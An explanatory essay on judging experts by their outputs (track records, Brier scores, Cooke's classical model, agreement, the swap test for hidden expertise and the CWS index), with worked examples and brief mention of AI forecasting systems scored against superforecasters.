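# Judging expertise from track record and agreement rather than from inner reasoning

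## The question of how to tell who is an expert

People depend on experts for most of what they believe about medicine, law, the weather or the safety of a bridge. They can seldom check what an expert tells them, but they can try to judge the expert. One approach, output-only assessment, uses only the expert's outputs: how often the answers turned out right, how well the expert's stated confidence matched the results, whether the expert judged the same case the same way twice, and how far other experts agree. It leaves aside the expert's inner reasoning, the process that leads from the evidence to the answer, which may differ from the expert's later account of it. Philosophers, psychologists, anthropologists and meteorologists have all worked on ways of judging experts, and they disagree about whether outputs are enough or whether someone also has to understand how the expert thinks.

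### The novice's problem

The question is hardest to avoid when two supposed experts contradict each other. On 27 January 2019 two German professors, the chest specialist Dieter Köhler and the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann, argued about nitrogen oxides on the television talk show *Anne Will*. Concern about these gases had led German politicians to discuss banning diesel cars from cities. EU law caps the concentration at 40 micrograms per cubic metre. The German Society for Pneumology had argued, from an analysis of 400 papers, that the gases harm old and ill people even below that cap. Köhler had answered with a paper that 113 other people signed, most of them doctors. He argued that if such small amounts were toxic, regular smokers would die within months, because they take in concentrations a million times higher. In *Experts*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann describes Köhler as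 quick-witted, with common sense on his side. He writes that Wichmann (whose name he spells Wiechmann) argued awkwardly and cited study after study, and that the audience did not know what to think.

Those viewers were novices as Alvin Goldman defines the term in *Experts* (2001), an older paper with the same short title. A novice either has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough to use them in choosing between rival experts. Scientists judging a colleague are better placed because they can start from their own beliefs about the subject.

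General principles about trusting what people say do not help much here. The philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley both hold that a hearer has some reason to accept a claim simply because a speaker makes it, unless there is stronger reason not to. But this gives the novice a reason to believe both professors, who cannot both be right. To choose between them, the novice needs evidence about the two speakers or about what other people think. Goldman compares the novice with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses tell incompatible stories. The juror did not see the crime but can still learn whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. The novice needs to find equivalent facts about an epidemiologist.

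In Plato's *Charmides*, written in the fourth century BC (Lamb's translation, 1927), Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from a man who only pretends to be one. He and Critias are discussing a supposed "science of science", a general knowledge of what one knows and does not know, and Socrates doubts that it would expose the pretender. The examiner would have to judge whether the doctor's words are true and his acts right in cases of health and disease, and nobody can do that without knowing medicine. So only a doctor can recognise another doctor. Socrates says that if people could tell who knew what, they would hand each task to someone who understood it, and households and states would run without error.

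The argument is narrower than it looks. *The Argument From Benefit*, a chapter in a modern commentary on the dialogue, points out that Socrates has in mind an expert, scientific way of telling the two apart, not the haphazard distinctions people ordinarily draw. The whole argument also depends on the premise that only a doctor can see whether a treatment was right, but a patient who gets better may be able to see that unaided.

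### Being an expert and having the name of one

Goldman concentrates on cognitive experts, whose expertise lies in knowing things, and sets aside people such as violinists and billiards players, whose expertise is mainly in doing things. A cognitive expert in a field has many true beliefs about it and the skills to apply them successfully to new questions. An expert must do better than the vast majority of people, but must also meet an absolute threshold, which Goldman admits is vague. If nearly everyone has many false beliefs about a subject, avoiding a few of them does not make someone an expert.

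The definition requires an expert to be able to answer new questions, so someone who had only memorised a thousand correct answers would not qualify. Goldman concedes a weaker sense of "expert" to people who find the definition too strict. In this sense, a scholar who knows all the evidence in a dispute, and what every prominent researcher makes of it, is an expert on the state of the debate, even if they are wrong about the main questions.

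Being an expert is different from being a reputed expert, someone whom many people believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. Grundmann notes that some geniuses go unrecognised and that charlatans are wrongly believed to be experts. On his account, the phrenologist Franz Gall was never an expert, because nobody can competently read personality from the shape of a skull. Goldman's definition therefore makes expertise a matter of being right, which a novice has trouble seeing, so the novice has to rely on signs of expertise.

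### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between rival experts, without claiming that the list is complete.

| Source of evidence | What the novice looks at | Does the novice have to follow the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The case each expert makes and the replies to the other side | Yes, to weigh the arguments; no, to notice who leaves objections unanswered |
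| Agreement | How many other experts take each side | No |
| Appraisals and credentials | Other experts' ratings, degrees, accreditation, work experience | No |
| Interests and biases | What each expert stands to gain from one answer | No |
| Track record | Past answers and how they turned out | No |

Someone who cannot follow any of the technical argument can therefore still use most of the list. This is Goldman's reply to the philosopher John Hardwig, who called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. A novice may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion but still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good.

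The sources are not equally independent of each other. Credentials are an indirect form of agreement, because the people who award them pass trainees who have mastered the approved methods and accept what the field takes to be its basic facts. Interests give a novice grounds for discounting somebody. Goldman cites 1999 research by Mark Friedberg and colleagues on published reports about new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. Knowing the sponsor helps in judging a drug study, but the absence of such an interest does little to show that an expert is competent. As Grundmann observes, plenty of honest and impartial people are not experts. Goldman thinks track record may be the best evidence a novice can get, though it is only occasionally available.

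Only track record and agreement are fully output-only ways to assess expertise. Agreement requires only the answers people gave, and a track record requires those answers and the results.

In the nitrogen oxide dispute, Köhler came across as slightly more convincing in debate. Both men were professors, so their titles didn't show who was the better expert. But Wichmann did research on the toxic effects of these gases, while Köhler, a hospital director who had written a textbook on lung medicine, never had. The overwhelming majority of scientists in the field also shared Wichmann's view. Viewers could have learned all this from Wikipedia, and Grundmann thinks it should have led them to trust Wichmann. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on research standing and agreement. Nobody in the story checked how either man's earlier judgments had turned out.

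### The basic terms

An answer key, or ground truth, is the set of correct answers used to mark judgments, as in an arithmetic test. Some judgments have no answer key. In an example from Assfalg and Erdfelder (2012), eyewitnesses to a road accident typically agree on some details and differ on others, and no list of right answers exists. *Test theory without an answer key* (Batchelder and Romney, 1988) treats this situation as a general problem in the theory of testing. A track record requires a key of some kind, because it compares an expert's past answers with how things turned out.

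Many experts give probabilities instead of flat answers, and these can be judged on two separate qualities. Probability calibration is how closely stated confidence matches frequency. In the standard illustration, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a probability of 30 percent happen 30 percent of the time in the long run. Resolution is how far the forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from those that do not.

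Calibration alone is not much of an achievement. Suppose that it rains on 60 of 200 days, or 30 percent. Anna forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning. Ben forecasts 90 percent on 50 days, and it rains on 45 of them; he forecasts 10 percent on the other 150, and it rains on 15. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help someone decide whether to take an umbrella. Anna's method is the standard example of zero resolution, which *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, illustrates with a system that always forecasts the long-run average chance.

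The reverse can also happen. If Ben had mixed up the labels and said 10 percent on the wet days and 90 percent on the dry ones, his forecasts would be badly wrong but would still sort the days into two very different groups. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, says in its definition of resolution that a forecast system can have it even when the forecasts are wrong. Some scoring formulas reward both qualities at once.

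Two other terms apply even when there is no answer key. Discrimination means giving different judgments to different cases, and consistency means giving the same judgment when the same case is repeated. A teacher who gives every essay a B is perfectly consistent but doesn't discriminate. Grades that range from A to F show discrimination, but the range means little if the teacher gives an essay an A on Tuesday and a clean copy of it a D on Thursday. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that both properties are necessary for expertise and combine them into a single index. The two properties are not sufficient, however, because a teacher who graded strictly by length would do very well on both.

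Agreement is how often judges give the same answer to the same question. If two dermatologists look at 100 moles and reach the same verdict on 85, they agree 85 percent of the time. Calculating this doesn't require knowing which moles were cancerous. A consensus score extends the idea to a group by measuring how close one judge comes to the pooled judgment of the others.

Some of these words mean different things in different fields. Meteorologists often say "reliability" for what statisticians call calibration. Weiss and Shanteau also use "consistency" and "discrimination" differently from the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which follows Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast checking. In the group's usage, "consistency" is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own best judgment, and "discrimination" concerns forecasting an outcome more often when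 it occurs.

"Calibration" causes the most confusion. Forecasters use the word for a property of a person's probabilities, while people who work with instruments use it for a procedure. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which keeps the official vocabulary of measurement, defines that procedure in two steps. The first is to establish how the instrument's readings relate to known values from measurement standards, including the uncertainties in both. The second is to use that relation to get from a reading to a result. Suppose a kitchen scale reads 1.02 kg with a certified one-kilogram weight on it. Calibration is finding this out, and a cook who then knows to subtract 20 grams near that weight can keep using the scale. According to CF Metrologie's *What is a calibration?*, the result may take the form of a statement, a curve, a table or a simple correction.

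An instrument can read wrong and still have an excellent calibration, whereas a forecaster whose 70 percents come true half the time is, by definition, badly calibrated. The terms "instrument calibration" and "probability calibration" distinguish these two senses. Goldman discusses a third, from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, in which a scientist "calibrates" a colleague by checking the colleague's opinions against the scientist's own, which a novice cannot do.

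### The main views and where they part

One view is that a scored record is enough to show expertise if a person's answers keep turning out right at about the rates they stated. Weiss and Shanteau's work supports a more modest claim for fields with no answer key, which is that consistently telling cases apart is a usable sign of expertise but doesn't guarantee correct answers. A third view uses agreement in place of the missing key. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) estimates from the answers alone both how much each informant knows about a culture and what the correct answers are. A fourth view opposes all three and holds that somebody has to examine the reasoning, because a person can give right answers without the competence that makes an expert.

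The disagreement comes down to three points, one of which is who can judge whether the answers were right. A track record helps a novice only if the novice, or someone the novice already has reason to trust, can tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Socrates thought only another doctor could do this for a doctor's answers.

*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) shows mathematically that, on yes-or-no questions, the judges who agree most with the others can be expected to be the most accurate, provided that the judges answer independently and are right more often than wrong on average. If they are usually wrong, the ranking reverses, and the most accurate judges can be expected to agree least with the others. Someone without an answer key has no direct way to tell which case applies.

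A good record may not carry over to new questions. Goldman's definition requires success on these, but a record contains only old ones. A doctor may have treated a thousand ordinary fevers well, but the next patient may have something else. Someone who understood the doctor's reasoning might be able to tell whether the same method would work on the new illness, while someone who knew only the results would need another reason to think the new case is enough like the old ones.

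## The case for judging experts by their scored track record

The main argument for scoring experts is that reputation is a poor guide to who will be right. In 1988, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professionals to estimate the chances of political events over the next five years, such as whether apartheid would end peacefully or Mikhail Gorbachev would lose power. As Mellers, Stone and colleagues note in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), these experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. They had the standing a novice would look for, but their forecasts did not reflect it. Supporters of scoring conclude that somebody should record experts' predictions, wait for the results and calculate how accurate the predictions were, without giving extra credit for arguing well.

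### The Brier score

Experts should not be able to improve their score by stating something they don't believe. A common choice for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square it. The score is the average of these squares:

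Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is each stated probability and o is each outcome. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. A forecaster who gives 75 percent to an event that then happens scores 0.0625. Mellers and colleagues report 0.125 for the same forecast because they also count the squared error on the event not happening, which doubles every score.

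Squaring the errors makes this a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's real belief gives the best expected score. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states q, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can change only the term (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes 70 percent and says so can expect a score of 0.21, while saying 100 percent would worsen it to 0.30. Without the squaring, exaggerating would give the better expected score, 0.30 against 0.42 for the honest forecaster. But squaring makes honesty best only for the expected score. In a contest where only first place counts, exaggerating can still improve the chance of winning, because it makes a very good score more likely as well as a very bad one.

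In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. Put all the forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group k contains nₖ forecasts with the stated probability fₖ, and a share oₖ of its events happened. Across all the groups, the share that happened is ō. Then:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The sum before the minus sign is miscalibration, the squared gap between the probabilities the forecaster gave and how often the events happened. The sum after it is resolution, which grows as the event rates in the forecaster's groups differ more from the overall rate. Resolution lowers the score, and lower scores are better, so a forecaster wants more of it. The last term is uncertainty, which depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen.

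Suppose seven of ten events happen. Forecaster A says 70 percent every time. Forecaster B says 90 percent for the seven that happen and 20 percent for the three that do not.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.019 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.019 |

A is like Anna with her daily 30 percent. B is slightly miscalibrated, since every event B gave 90 percent happened and none of those B gave 20 percent did, but B separated the two kinds of event completely and gets a far better score. If B had swapped the two numbers, resolution would still be 0.21, but miscalibration and the Brier score would both rise to 0.691.

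Scores on different sets of events are not comparable, because the uncertainty term varies with the events. In a desert where it rains on 1 percent of days, a forecaster can say 1 percent every morning and score 0.0099, which is better than B's score, without any skill at telling wet days from dry ones. The split also needs many forecasts at each stated probability. If a forecaster gives a different number every time, each event is in a group of its own, and the formula then gives perfect resolution whatever the forecasts were. The ten events used here to illustrate the arithmetic are too few to show that B is an expert.

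### Choosing forecasters by score

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world politics. Five university-based groups competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts. Each question had a definite answer and a closing date. One was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011.

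The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped run, recruited people through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and spent about two hours on psychological and political knowledge tests, but they did not need a career in foreign affairs. In the first year the researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions, which combined three training options (probabilistic reasoning, imagining scenarios, or none) with three ways of working (alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in a team of about 15). Random assignment let the researchers separate the effects of training and teamwork from the abilities people brought with them.

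The project then chose an elite by score alone, so nobody had to approve of how these people reasoned, or even know it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the top 2 percent of first-year performers were put in teams together, and those teams beat all the other groups. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years instead of slipping back towards the average.

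Selection only partly explains the elite teams' success, however. Their members also shared more news and asked each other more questions than people in other teams did. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues cite identifying talent as one of five reasons for the project's wins, alongside training, teamwork, the elite teams and the algorithms that combined the forecasts.

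The project did study how good forecasters think. Mellers and colleagues examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events and found that the most accurate forecasters were better at inductive reasoning, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about politics. They also spent longer on questions and updated their forecasts more often. But the researchers needed the scores to learn which habits went with accuracy. Without scores, anyone choosing forecasters by their habits would have had to guess which habits mattered.

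AI systems can be scored the same way, and they now do about as well as the best human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. Chance could easily produce a gap that small (p = 0.935), whereas in the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions,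 so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute also lists the old baseline among its caveats.

### Treating an expert as a statistical hypothesis

Tournaments suit yes-or-no questions that resolve within months. Governments also need estimates of quantities that nobody will be able to check for decades, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Roger Cooke developed his classical model for this kind of problem at Delft University of Technology. The model scores experts on other questions from their field, and those scores determine how much each expert's opinion counts on the question that matters. Officials and scientists have used it on nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long eruption on the island of Montserrat.

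The analyst first collects test questions, often about ten, whose answers the experts do not know but the analyst knows or soon will. Unpublished measurements are a typical source. For each question, experts give three values that they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of falling below. These 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers into four ranges. If an expert's probabilities are right, 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers should fall in these ranges in the long run.

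Cooke treats this claim as a statistical hypothesis and tests it. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell in each range, and p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares, the mismatch is their relative information:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

An empty range adds zero. The result is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. The analyst multiplies the result by twice the number of questions and compares the product with a standard reference curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives a p-value, roughly the chance that an expert with correct probabilities would show a mismatch at least this large. Harkema (2022) gives these steps and their formulas in *Is every expert equal?*.

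Suppose Clara and David each answer ten questions. For Clara, the true answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times in the four ranges. The two outer ranges each contribute 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) and the two inner ranges each contribute 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), so the relative information is 0.751. The statistic is twenty times this, or 15.0, and the p-value is about 0.002. Clara is badly overconfident, because six of the ten true answers fell outside ranges that she thought had a 90 percent chance of containing them. For David, the true answers fall 0, 5, 5 and 0 times in the four ranges. The relative information is 0.105, the statistic is 2.1 and the p-value is about 0.55.

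David's ranges may be a little too wide, since on average one answer in ten should fall outside them, but ten questions are too few to tell. If the same pattern continued over 20 questions, the p-value would drop to about 0.24. The p-value therefore depends on the amount of evidence as well as the size of the error, and it is not the probability that the expert is well calibrated. Cooke originally called this p-value the calibration score. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer "statistical accuracy", because engineers who heard "calibration" thought somebody was adjusting the experts' answers.

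An expert could protect this score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds a score for informativeness. The analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10 percent at each end. The informativeness score measures how much more concentrated an expert's probabilities are than an even spread over that interval:

Informativeness = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

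Here rᵢ is the share of the interval that range i covers. The analyst works this out for each question and averages the results. Suppose that on every question the interval runs from 0 to 100, Clara's percentiles are 40, 50 and 60, and David's are 20, 50 and 80. Clara's informativeness is then about 1.15 and David's about 0.23.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Clara's product is about 0.002 and David's is about 0.125, so David receives 98 percent of the weight even though Clara's ranges are much narrower. The p-value usually affects the weights more than informativeness does, because it can fall by a factor of thousands while informativeness changes only by a factor of a few. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. In the usual version, the analyst gives no weight to experts whose p-value is below a cut-off,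 and picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

### How experts do on Cooke's test

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies carried out after 2006, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed the calibration test at the 5 percent level. If all of them had been well calibrated, about 490 should have passed. Still, most of the studies had one or two experts who passed. These results are the best evidence for scoring in this work, because all 516 had been recruited as experts, yet most could not accurately say how uncertain they were.

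The figure probably makes experts look somewhat worse than they are. The test assumes that the questions are independent, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that it can fail too many well-calibrated experts when they aren't. In a study of political violence, 8 of the 21 test questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If terrorism surged worldwide that year, an expert who did not foresee it would be wrong in the same direction on all eight, and the test would count that one surprise as eight separate errors. In Calleo's simulations with strongly related questions, the standard test failed up to 68 percent of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should fail 5 percent.

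Calleo then rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies. About 75 percent had a p-value below 0.05 on the usual assumption that the questions are independent. If the questions carried only half as much information as their number suggests, the share would fall to about 53 percent. That halving is hypothetical for most of the studies, but for three of them Calleo estimated the dependence from the data and found that 18 to 21 questions were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones. Other reasonable assumptions gave noticeably different numbers. All 15 experts on political violence who had answered every question scored below 0.001 on the standard test, and after correction the best of them reached only about 0.05. So the claim that many experts misjudge their own uncertainty still holds, but the exact pass rate is uncertain.

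### Weighting by score or counting everyone equally

A score can identify poor experts without being precise enough to set experts' weights. An alternative is to weight all experts equally. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), a paper on surveys of inflation forecasts, describes equal weighting as widely used in institutions and hard to beat in practice.

Averaging the estimates of two unbiased experts halves the error variance if their errors are independent and have the same variance. An analyst who drops one of them because of a few unlucky answers loses that benefit. But if one expert's error variance is four times the other's, the plain average has 1.25 times the variance of the better expert alone, so it would be better to ignore the worse expert. Giving the better expert 80 percent of the weight and the other 20 percent would do better still, with 0.8 times the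 better expert's variance. Performance weights therefore help when experts differ a lot and the test questions reveal the difference. If the experts are similar or the test is short, the weights mostly reflect luck.

In 2008, Robert Clemen questioned tests of the classical model that set the weights and judged the result on the same questions, since the weights will naturally seem to work well. He therefore left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the prediction for the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same method on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but the advantage was no longer significant when they extended the analysis to 40 studies.

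Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. An expert who did badly on a question gains weight when the analyst removes it, and the combined forecast is then scored on that same question. They prefer to set the weights on 80 percent of the test questions and compare the two methods on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. With ten questions there are 45 splits. Performance weights won this comparison in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended it to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42. If each study were a fair coin toss, the chance of 42 or more wins would be about two in ten million.

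Performance weights won on Cooke's own combined score, which multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness. Equal weights did better on statistical accuracy alone, with an average p-value of 0.54 against 0.43, but performance weights gave narrower ranges, which more than made up for this in the combined score. For someone choosing the height of a sea wall, a narrower range that is slightly less trustworthy may not be an improvement. Colson and Cooke also cite a check that does not use the combined score. Eggstaff and colleagues tried the methods on many splits of the older studies, and the true answer was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74 percent of 75 million predictions. These predictions reuse the same questions repeatedly, so they provide far less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would, but the result does favour performance weights.

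The weights can be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions were used. Cooke and colleagues accept that their comparison supports the method, not any particular set of weights. They also argue that the differences between experts are too large to be luck, based on a test that reshuffles the experts' answers.

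Critics also complain that the p-value is not a proper scoring rule. Colson and Cooke answer that the full procedure is proper in the long run if the analyst uses the optimised cut-off. But the cut-off may make the forecasts worse. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, set the weights on 20 test questions and then measured the error on 40 new ones, using a proper scoring rule for percentiles in place of Cooke's combined score. Performance weights without a cut-off had 13 to 19 percent less error than equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the advantage shrank to almost nothing. Real panels may behave differently, because these experts were simulated and Calleo deliberately made a quarter or half of them miscalibrated.

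Other recent work suggests that scores are most useful for limiting the influence of bad experts. Harkema concluded this from 50 studies that used the classical model, where the best expert stood out most when the gap between best and worst was large. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of AI language models. Equal weights were competitive when all the models were strong, but Cooke's weights were clearly better when the group included unreliable ones. A record also helps less when the experts keep changing. In *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026), methods that relied only on past performance did relatively poorly on a long-running survey of economic forecasters, possibly because people kept joining and leaving it.

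This evidence gives an analyst good reason to score experts and reduce the weight of those who do very badly, but much less reason to give nearly all the weight to the top scorer after ten questions.

### Testing whether experts know something the data do not show

An expert can also be worth consulting despite having a worse record than a simple formula. Suppose an outcome depends on a patient's blood pressure and on something the patient mentions in conversation. A formula that uses only the blood pressure may use it precisely. A doctor may use both, but crudely, and so make more mistakes overall. The doctor still has information that the formula lacks, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal it.

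Alur, Laine and colleagues devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). Call the recorded data X, the outcome Y and the expert's prediction Ŷ. If the expert has nothing to add, then among cases with the same X, knowing Ŷ says nothing further about Y. In statistical terms, Y and Ŷ are independent given X. The test looks for evidence against this in four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
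2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, and see how often the swapped predictions do at least as well as the real ones.

If the expert uses only the recorded data, swapping the predictions for two cases with identical records should improve accuracy as often as it reduces it. If swapping nearly always reduces accuracy, the expert must have been telling the cases apart by something outside the record. The share of swapped versions that are at least as accurate as the original works as a p-value. This p-value becomes less reliable as the paired cases become less alike.

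The researchers applied this to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. Hospitals can base this decision on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which rates risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42 percent of the patients met at least one of these criteria.

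| Decision rule | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing admission who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

A simple cut-off at a score of 2 would have missed very few patients and avoided many unnecessary admissions. But the doctors were clearly trying not to send a seriously ill person home, so the share of correct decisions is not a fair summary of what they were doing. Someone who looked only at that share might replace the doctors with the score.

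The swap test, however, showed that the doctors were using information that the nine facts left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions changed the number of errors in only 44, because in the other pairs the doctors had treated both patients alike or both patients had the same outcome. Of those 44 swaps, 42 made the decisions worse and 2 made them better. In 1,000 rounds of random swapping, the swapped decisions never did as well as the real ones. No formula built on the nine facts alone, however complicated, could therefore capture everything the doctors knew.

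Alur and colleagues got this result from outputs and recorded data, without modeling how the doctors made their decisions. The result does not show what the doctors noticed, though one possibility is whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and which the score ignores. It also does not show which doctors are good, because the data combine the decisions of many.

The test also assumes that the expert's decision does not change the outcome, but in a hospital it might. If some patients received urgent treatment only because they were already on a ward, admission would have helped produce the result that made it look correct. The researchers think this problem is limited because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the treatment, and because they could see which discharged patients came back.

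## The case for testing an expert like a measuring instrument

Brier scores, Cooke's classical model and the swap test all need outcomes to compare an expert's answers with, but many professional judgments never get an outcome. Nobody can look up the correct sentence for a burglar, grade for an essay or verdict on a film. In 2003 David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed testing experts in such fields the way people test measuring instruments.

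A person can find two kinds of fault in a bathroom scale without knowing what anybody weighs. The scale may fail to discriminate, showing the same weight for a small child and a large adult, or it may be inconsistent, showing three different weights for the same adult within a minute. Weiss and Shanteau looked for the same two faults in people.

### An index that needs no correct answers

Their measure is a ratio, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, named after themselves and the statistician William Cochran:

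CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Weiss and Shanteau left open how to measure the two parts. When the answers are numbers, researchers use quantities from the analysis of variance. Suppose a judge rates k cases n times each. Write xᵢⱼ for the j-th rating of case i, x̄ᵢ for the average rating of case i and x̄ for the average of all the ratings. Then:

Discrimination = n Σ (x̄ᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1)

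Inconsistency = Σ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ)² / (k(n − 1))

Discrimination is the mean square between cases, which grows as the judge's average ratings for different cases spread out. Inconsistency is the mean square within repeats, which grows as the judge's ratings of the same case differ more. On a long test, someone who answered at random would score about 1.

Suppose three doctors rate how ill three patients are on a scale from 1 to 10. Each doctor sees each patient's file twice.

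| Doctor | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 5, 6 | 9, 9 | 24.5 | 0.17 | 147 |
| B | 3, 6 | 5, 4 | 7, 6 | 2.67 | 1.83 | 1.5 |
| C | 9, 9 | 6, 5 | 2, 2 | 24.5 | 0.17 | 147 |

A's average ratings, 2, 5.5 and 9, are far apart, and A changed only one rating, by one point. B's averages are 4.5, 4.5 and 6.5, and B's two ratings of the first patient are three points apart. A therefore does far better than B on the index.

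C gave A's ratings in reverse order and gets the same index, 147, because the index uses no information about how ill each patient really is. If A and C are both rating the severity of the illness, at least one of them must be wrong. The index can even favour the worse judge, as it favours C over B if the true severities are 2, 5.5 and 9. B's ratings are then off by 2 points on average and C's by nearly 5.

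Three patients are also far too few for a real test. If A's second rating of Patient 2 had been 7 instead of 6, the index would have dropped from 147 to 37. If it had been 5, there would have been no inconsistency, and the formula would have divided by zero. Scores also depend on which cases are used. Almost anyone can tell a mild cold from a heart attack, so scores are comparable only between judges who saw the same cases.

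### Does a high index go with skill?

Researchers can check the index against accuracy only on tasks with correct answers. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) chose two such tasks in *Criteria for performance evaluation*. They ranked people by the index, which does not use the correct answers, and compared this ranking with one based on accuracy.

In the first task, 20 students in Los Angeles estimated the sums and products of pairs of two- and three-digit numbers. Each problem stayed on the screen for only three to five seconds, because the researchers wanted quick estimates instead of worked calculations. Every student saw 64 problems at each of three levels of difficulty, for both addition and multiplication, and saw them all twice.

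In the second task, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a cross taped on artificial turf, from 1.2, 1.4 or 1.5 metres away. Accuracy depended on how close the ball stopped to the cross. The index used only how far the ball rolled, not how far away the cross was or whether the ball went in the right direction.

The table gives the rank correlations with accuracy, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated.

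| Measure | Mental arithmetic | Putting |
|---|---|---|
| CWS index | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Closeness to the group's average answer | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Fit to the correct process model | 0.05 | Not tested |

The index detected some of the differences in skill, but these figures are rough because there were few participants. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 0.75 for arithmetic and from about 0.15 to 0.9 for putting.

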